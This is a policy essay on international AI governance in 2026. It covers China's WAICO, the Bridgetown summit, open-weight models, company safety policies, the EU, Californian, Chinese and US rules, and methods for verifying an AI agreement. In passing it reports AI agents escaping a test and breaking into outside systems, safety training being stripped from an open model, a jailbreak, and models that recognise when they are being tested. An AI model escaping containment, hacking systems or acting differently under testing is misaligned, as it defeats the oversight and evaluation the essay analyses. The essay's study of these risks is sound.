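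China has made this case for years. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 stated that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. It also called for testing based on a system's level of risk, human control of AI, and discussions within the UN on a new international institution. In December 2024 Fu told the Council that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). When the UN created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, Ma welcomed both as a significant step (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

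Much of this is compatible with Guterres's call. In September Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, and for a global governance framework with broad consensus soon. But in Xinhua's account he did not ask for independent oversight of frontier models. His emphasis on sovereignty suggests that China would resist an overseer that could overrule a government.

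China also has commercial reasons for its position. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and freer trade in chips would ease their main handicap. China does not always follow its own principle, either. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals that foreign manufacturers need. A small country could still benefit from the rivalry, because two competing suppliers usually offer better terms than one.

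### The organisation in Shanghai

China's largest proposal since 2023 is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

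Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi described WAICO as an answer to the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China shared the training places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year.

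Fu calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, yet WAICO is outside the UN system. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of China's ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure". Guterres attended the signing, and in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026) he called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. WAICO and the UN can coexist if WAICO mainly trains people and the UN hosts talks on rules. If WAICO started writing its own technical standards, it could add to the split Fu warned about.

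### Brazil and South Korea

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the General Assembly on 22 September that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, Xinhua reported. He said that failing to regulate large technology companies and AI would be an "unforgivable historical omission". Brazil is a founding member of WAICO, but Lula's speech was closer to Bengio's case for regulation than to Fu's case against barriers.

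Regulating American technology companies can provoke trade retaliation. When Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025, he gave Brazilian court orders against American social media companies as one of his reasons. The United States would find it harder to punish many countries for applying the same rule, so a middle-sized country has a reason to prefer common rules to acting alone.

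South Korean President Lee Jae Myung told the Assembly that AI could bring new prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". South Korea plans a global AI hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and researchers would work on problems such as climate change, health and food security.

South Korea is a rich country and an American ally. Its companies make much of the memory used in AI chips, so it can expect to sell to both leading developers and countries trying to catch up. Lee's hub is mainly a plan for using AI well. It would not by itself restrain a frontier developer, and Lee did not present it as a substitute for rules.

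### Barbados and the kill switch

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no company developing frontier AI. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, who co-hosted the Bridgetown summit with Guterres, said that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. According to allAfrica, Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

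Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted, as a "condition of the sale", a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can easily block users in one country. The harder problem for Barbados is its weak bargaining power, because a large company could decline to sell there. A kill switch also works only on models that people in Barbados use, so it would not stop an agent abroad from breaking into a Barbadian bank.

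National rules may also fail to secure compensation. A Barbadian court could order a Californian company to pay, but if the company had no assets in Barbados, the bank would need an American court to enforce the judgment. An international agreement on liability could make enforcement much easier. National choice therefore gives a small state less protection than it gives China, which has a huge market and its own developers.

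### The Bridgetown Call to Action

Xinhua reported that more than 250 representatives of governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended the summit on 23 November. The organisers had expected about 150, including ministers from Norway and Finland, members of the Scientific Panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Military AI was not on the agenda.

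Xinhua reported that "the summit issued" the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The UN had said that it planned no negotiated outcome, and published accounts record no vote or signatures by states. The Call is therefore best understood as an appeal from the organisers and participants that commits no government, including those that sent ministers.

The Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The participants' other requests, as Xinhua reported them, were:

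- support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI models under human control
- stronger institutions to manage AI risks and respond to them, particularly in the Global South
- a basic level of computing power for every country, through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems.

Finland and Norway had started an initiative on human control in September. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the initiative, up from 22 states in September.

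Three days before Guterres pressed for his framework at the summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it in terms that would suit supporters of national choice. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said, but something countries could use to "build up their own national AI safety infrastructure", Global Issues reported. A government could accept such a framework without giving up any power. But if each country decides how much of it to use, AI companies in California and Hangzhou will still answer mainly to their own governments, which would not satisfy supporters of common rules.

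### Whether a state must be able to test AI

Mottley argued in Bridgetown that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, Xinhua reported. A health ministry deciding whether clinics may use a chatbot, for example, would need to know whether the chatbot gives safe advice in the local language and about local diseases. The developer may have tested it only in English, with American patients in mind. A ministry without its own testers has to trust the company or a foreign government, neither of which is accountable to the country's citizens.

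The same country may also be unable to respond when something goes wrong. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six. The World Bank counts about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have none.

Richer countries face a similar problem. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models rather than "depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua.

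One objection is that countries already rely on one another's tests. Barbados does not need its own aircraft laboratory because it can accept the American or European regulator's work. A regional centre could test AI models for several countries at much lower cost than a laboratory in each.

Aviation also offers a reason for caution about this. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States, whose regulator had certified it. Dozens of other countries also acted before the United States did. These countries had not retested the aircraft, but they had the legal power to ground it and were willing to do so on limited evidence.

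Most countries therefore need less than Mottley's argument might suggest: tests for local languages and conditions, which neighbours can share, and the legal power to refuse a system that looks unsafe. They don't each need to repeat the most expensive tests for biological or cyber capabilities.

However, local testing protects people only from systems used locally. If a country has no frontier developer, its protection from harm from abroad depends on rules in the countries that have one.

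### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, adapt it to another language and keep sensitive data on their own computers. Independent researchers can test it without asking permission. In Shanghai, Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" and said developing countries needed models they could adapt.

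Open models also protect a country from losing access, whereas customers of a closed model have no copy to use if a government or company withdraws it. The Trump administration imposed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models in mid-2026, according to an article that Tanner and colleagues cite. A speaker at an AI summit in Delhi in February argued that open standards could keep a few frontier companies from monopolising governance, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*.

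But if researchers discover after an open model's release that it can help make a biological weapon, the developer can delete only its own copy. Safeguards are also easy to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid a Meta model's safety training for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

Fu and Mottley both support the third view, but their proposals conflict. Fu wants more open models, while Mottley wants a kill switch, which cannot shut down a model that people have already downloaded. The Bridgetown participants' demand for human control of frontier models raises the same difficulty, because control is hard to restore once a model has been widely copied.

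Supporters of open release can reply that closed models are dangerous too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other systems in 2026 came from companies that keep their best models closed. Delangue argues that open release also lets defenders use and study the same tools as attackers. And because the best open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, researchers have some warning of what the next open model will be able to do.

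Supporters of restrictions can answer that a few months is a short time to prepare hospitals or power grids for a new kind of attack. Defence may also lag for reasons that open access does not fix. For example, a country without an incident response team can do little with six months' warning.

One compromise is to publish most models but withhold any that show specific dangerous abilities in testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposes a framework for "responsible openness", including open licences with safeguards. A licence can bind a hospital or a company, but criminals will ignore it, so the most dangerous models would need stricter controls.

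Most countries would lose little under this compromise today, since translation, farming advice and basic medical help don't require a model that can design pathogens. They would lose more if useful and dangerous abilities became harder to separate. The choice of threshold would also revive the fear of a locked-in lead, especially if American companies wrote the tests and Chinese open models failed them. Developing countries would have good reason to demand a say in those tests and access to the withheld models for approved uses.

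### Competition for money and attention

Access and safety also compete for governments' attention. The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on the dangers of frontier systems. The declaration from the Delhi summit in February 2026 does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. It says only that "potential security aspects remain important" and relies on voluntary measures. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported that the declaration stressed affordable computing, data and open-source models, although one of its seven themes covered trust.

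The change happened because more governments joined the later summits, and many of them were more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. Governments were also the only group to rank capacity-building above safety in the consultations before the Global Dialogue.

Mottley answers that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country needs skilled people and computers both to use AI and to check it. This is only partly true, because a testing laboratory serves both aims but cheap computing for local businesses mostly serves access. According to allAfrica, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Advocates of common safeguards would reply that faster adoption without local tests also exposes more people to faulty systems.

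A shared regional pool of 10,000 chips would cost 300 million dollars, assuming 30,000 dollars per chip and not counting buildings and electricity. That is a tenth of what Guterres wants for the Global Fund for AI. The pool could run, adapt and test many existing models, but it would not put a region on equal terms with frontier companies, whose largest data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Its owners could reserve a share of its computing time for safety tests.

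Rules for frontier developers would cost poor countries much less money, since the developers could pay for most of the testing, but they would still take up diplomats' time, and small states have few diplomats who know the subject. A combined agreement could help, with richer countries paying for capacity and poorer ones supporting safety rules. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer took this approach. In 1990 its parties set up a fund to help developing countries replace those chemicals, and China and India, which had held out over the cost, joined within two years.

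## What voluntary and national safeguards cover and what they leave out

Governments would have little reason to negotiate such an agreement if existing safeguards worked. By late 2026, an American frontier developer was subject to its own safety policy, a California law, an EU law and a federal arrangement whose terms are secret. China regulates AI services that companies offer to the public there.

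| Safeguard | Scope | Main duties | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Companies that choose to have one | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards to match | The company and any outsiders it invites | Bad publicity |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful | Documentation; for the most powerful, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The EU AI Office | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
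| California's SB 53 | Models whose training took more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | State officials, mostly from developers' own reports | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| China's generative AI rules | Services open to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, registration, control of content | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service and penalties under other laws |
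| US federal arrangement | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Early access for the government, officially voluntary | Federal agencies | No published penalty; export controls in one case |

### Company policies since the Seoul summit

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu signed, but DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, did not.

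The Seoul commitments helped spread the use of safety frameworks. Only a few companies had one before Seoul, and twelve published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lawmakers have also taken up the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulation that requires developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

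But no one has the authority to rule on whether a company has kept its commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish a short account of its safety testing. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the matter ended there.

A company can also change its promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to stop training more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, as Perrigo reported in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). One of its reasons was that a promise by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The racing argument predicts this, and it happened at a company that takes the dangers more seriously than most.

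Scorecards from 2025 also show uneven results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 graded seven companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI as capable as people. The institute campaigns to halt the riskiest AI development, but outside experts gave the grades. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. On average, companies earned just over half of the available points overall and 17 percent of those for protecting models against theft. Both scorecards relied heavily on public information, so a company with good but secret security would have scored badly.

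### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That speedup was the first of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down.

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

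In August, Anthropic published a risk report that put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

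The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because the threshold was 2 and readers of the public version could not tell how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

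In a separate assessment, most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

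METR's evidence shows that the public version of the August report sounded more certain than the private one, though it does not prove that the report was wrong. Any regulator or foreign government that relied on the public version would have misjudged how much time it had.

Outsiders still cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern if acceleration is dangerous, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic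 veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

The August report also disclosed a failure that the company had missed. A classifier, software that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content, left a gap in protection against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Yet no law required Anthropic to publish that failure or give METR access. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff, more than METR had expected. Voluntary policies can also improve quickly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February risk report, objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold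 for automated research. But because these policies are voluntary, a company can also loosen its thresholds whenever it chooses.

### The EU, California and China

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the EU AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

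A July 2026 law known as the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses of AI will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Privacy Forum timeline, 2026).

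The EU AI Act exempts military uses, and its duties for general-purpose models apply to those that companies put on the EU market. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research in California has no such duties under it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers some of that internal use. Large developers of models above the computing threshold must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The promises in these large developers' frameworks are therefore no longer purely voluntary, although each company still decides what to promise.

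The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside testing and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody at Hugging Face and had escaped from a test, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the incident under this law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the law with a draft federal bill, which would not require actual harm but omits the clause on deception.

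State AI laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to override or penalise those the administration considers burdensome, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but Congress can override them.

China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register the underlying algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Chinese regulators can therefore stop a product before release, which California's cannot. But the tests mostly cover content, such as politically forbidden text, discrimination and violations of privacy. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. China's official AI safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

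### The US federal arrangement

The US federal government has no general law on frontier AI, but it intervened more forcefully than any other government in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It has three main steps:

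- Agencies devise classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

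The order calls this framework voluntary and states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. The order bases the threshold only on cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not meet it.

Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version. It used export controls, which legally limit what foreigners may obtain. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred access by any foreign national, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone.

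The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen the jailbreak expose only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It believed that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

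The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and access began to return on 1 July. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

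The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from this sequence that the framework is voluntary in name only. When OpenAI received its own request, it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It complied, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. According to the article, a company that needs the government's approval to release a model in effect needs a licence.

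The argument is persuasive about these two companies, but whether they show a licensing system is less clear. A licensing system treats every similar product alike, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The think tank is left-leaning and critical of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one president can decide in secret which companies may release a model and who gets it first.

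The administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing for information about it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for Guterres's call because other countries cannot help test a model if American officials deny them access to it.

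Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have used government-licensed outside auditors and fined companies $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal proposal so far but harmful on balance, because it would have overridden state safety laws. There were three newer proposals by early December, but none has passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models, and one would also let it limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

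National action had already worked without a treaty in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The American directive also needed no treaty, and it took effect within hours and applied worldwide.

### Claude Fable 5 across jurisdictions

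The testing of Fable 5 shows how voluntary and national safeguards work together. Anthropic voluntarily arranged for the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations to try to defeat the model's safeguards before its launch, and they spent thousands of hours in total doing so. The British institute has some of the best testers in any government, but it had no legal right to test an American model.

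When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had duties in both California and the EU. Both require a documented safety framework, so Anthropic could use much of the same material for both. But the EU AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. If its officials had found the jailbreak in June, they could have raised it with Anthropic but not fined the company or ordered changes. Since August they have been able to do both, because Fable 5 is too new to qualify for the grace period.

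The American directive then cut off customers in Europe, Asia and everywhere else. No other government had a legal say in the decision, and any that relied on the model had to find a replacement that evening. The directive's ban on foreign nationals also covered the British testers, so a measure meant to improve security excluded some of the people who had been checking the model.

China's registration rules never applied to Anthropic's models, because the company does not offer them there. If a Fable agent broke into a Chinese computer, China could investigate the break-in but could not inspect how Anthropic had tested the agent.

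Suppose instead that the agent broke into an Australian government database, as an OpenAI agent did in 2026, and that nobody was hurt. California's law would probably not require a report. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report would go to the EU AI Office. The US executive order does not require incident reports. Australian officials might therefore learn of the break-in only if Anthropic chose to tell them or they discovered it themselves.

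### Which gaps need an international rule

The record supports Guterres's view that voluntary safeguards are not enough. Companies have dropped or rewritten promises, and METR could examine Anthropic only because the company let it. National measures are indeed uneven, but much of the unevenness comes from laws that governments have not yet written.

American law could close most gaps in the oversight of American companies. A regulator could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, keep it confidential and still act on it. The regulator could also set thresholds that a company cannot rewrite, and cover internal models and biological risks as well as cyber abilities. California could require reports of near misses by changing one definition. Congress could publish the criteria for blocking a model and give companies a right of appeal. Since so much frontier AI comes from the United States,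 these changes would also protect people elsewhere. China could do the same for its developers by adding tests for dangerous abilities to its existing approvals.

International rules are needed where one government's authority ends:

- **Warning foreign victims.** The country where a developer is based can order it to notify governments abroad, but an international rule would give every country the same right to a warning.
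- **Testing models from abroad.** Britain can refuse to admit an untested American model to its market. Only an agreement with the United States could guarantee that its testers keep access when Washington restricts the model.
- **Open models.** A country that bans a dangerous release at home remains exposed if another country allows it, because developers lose control of published weights, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out.
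- **Pacing.** The United States and China could each slow their own developers by law, but neither law would assure the other government that its rival was slowing down too.

The first two could start as agreements between a few countries. Agreements on open models and pacing must include every country that could produce such a model, and pacing also needs a way for rivals to check one another.

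## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reported this two months later in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. No agreement gave competitors or foreign governments a way to confirm OpenAI's account. An agreement between rivals would need to provide one, because each would be relying on the other's claims when it slowed down.

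Suppose the United States and China both promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking of such rules into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- Each declared model came from the training run that the country reported.
- The model has the properties that the agreement requires, such as a low enough score on a test for dangerous abilities.
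- Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- Nobody in the country has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, big enough to break the limit.

A government that wanted to cheat would falsify whichever claim was hardest to check, so even excellent inspections of known data centres would achieve little if the government could easily hide another one. Baker and colleagues considered only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. This includes training a frontier model but excludes smaller projects, some of which could also be dangerous.

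Six kinds of check could help:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Missing chips and large undeclared data centres | Small or well-hidden sites; what the chips are doing | Sites, owners and customers | Sales records and satellites work now; no international register |
| Reporting large training runs | Runs above the limit, if the reports are true | False or missing reports | Plans, methods and computing power | Easy to require; proof of accuracy still in development |
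| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and, with monitoring devices, undeclared work | Work between visits; unknown sites | Models, code and military projects | Visits possible now; continuous monitoring largely untested |
| Testing models before release | Dangerous abilities that the tests cover | Models for internal use; abilities that a model hides | Unreleased abilities and weaknesses in safeguards | In use, mostly with the company's consent |
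| Protecting whistleblowers | Cheating that staff know about | Projects with few, loyal staff | Trade and state secrets | Needs no new technology |
| Reporting incidents | Failures that developers notice | Failures that they overlook or conceal | Security flaws and attack methods | Some national rules; no common system |

### Finding the chips

AI chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

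Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are Chinese-owned and the rest belong to small companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the total.

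Satellites can help find large data centres. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could actively hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger size would make this difficult.

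An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so reaching 10^26 operations would take about nine and a half months with 10,000 of them, or a month with 100,000.

A newer method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as strong and unintrusive but novel. The method works only for chips whose owners take part, and it does not show what a chip is doing.

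### Checking what the chips do

A developer could report each large training run in advance, including the number of chips, the duration and the resulting model. Inspectors would need evidence that the report was true. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of such evidence: logs from security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust, then compare the results.

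Each of these could expose a model or the methods behind it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that an ideal check would reveal only whether a state had complied. If a check reveals much more, a state may prefer an arms race.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the code. The method would not detect undeclared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that an AI system read a company's code and report only apparent breaches to human inspectors. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system saw all of the code and that nobody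 had tampered with it.

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that giving inspectors physical access to data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Monthly visits to 1,000 of them would mean 12,000 inspections a year, about four times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out.

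The less mature the verification technology is, the more access governments would have to give foreign inspectors, and they may refuse. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that distrust between major powers could make inspections politically unacceptable, particularly at sensitive sites that house data centres or state AI research.

### Tests, whistleblowers and incident reports

An outside tester can question a model over a secure connection without receiving a copy, so testing puts fewer secrets at risk than an inspection. But the tester has to know that the company will use the same model it submitted. Tests of public products also miss models that companies keep for their own research, which matter most if the fear is that AI will speed up AI development. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, especially since some models recognise when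 someone is testing them.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no sensor would pick up, such as an order to falsify a report. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the checks closest to ready, but say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are. Suppose each employee of a secret project had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one would report it that year would be 63 percent with 200 employees, but below 10 percent with 20. It would be lower still in a country where informants feared prison or harm to their families. A programme could offer them safety abroad and limit the loss of secrets by accepting only confidential reports about breaches of the agreement.

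Incident reports are weak evidence that a country is keeping to a limit. A country that reports nothing might have safe systems, poor monitoring or incidents it is hiding. Reports become more useful when both the developer and the victim have to file one, because inspectors can then compare the two accounts.

### How likely detection has to be

In the earlier example, developers A and B get 3 points each if both pause and 1 each if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 4. Suppose A promises to pause but secretly races. If inspectors catch A, which happens with probability *p*, B starts racing too and A gets 1 point. Otherwise A gets 4. A's average from cheating is therefore 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, which is less than the 3 points it gets from keeping the agreement if *p* is above one third.

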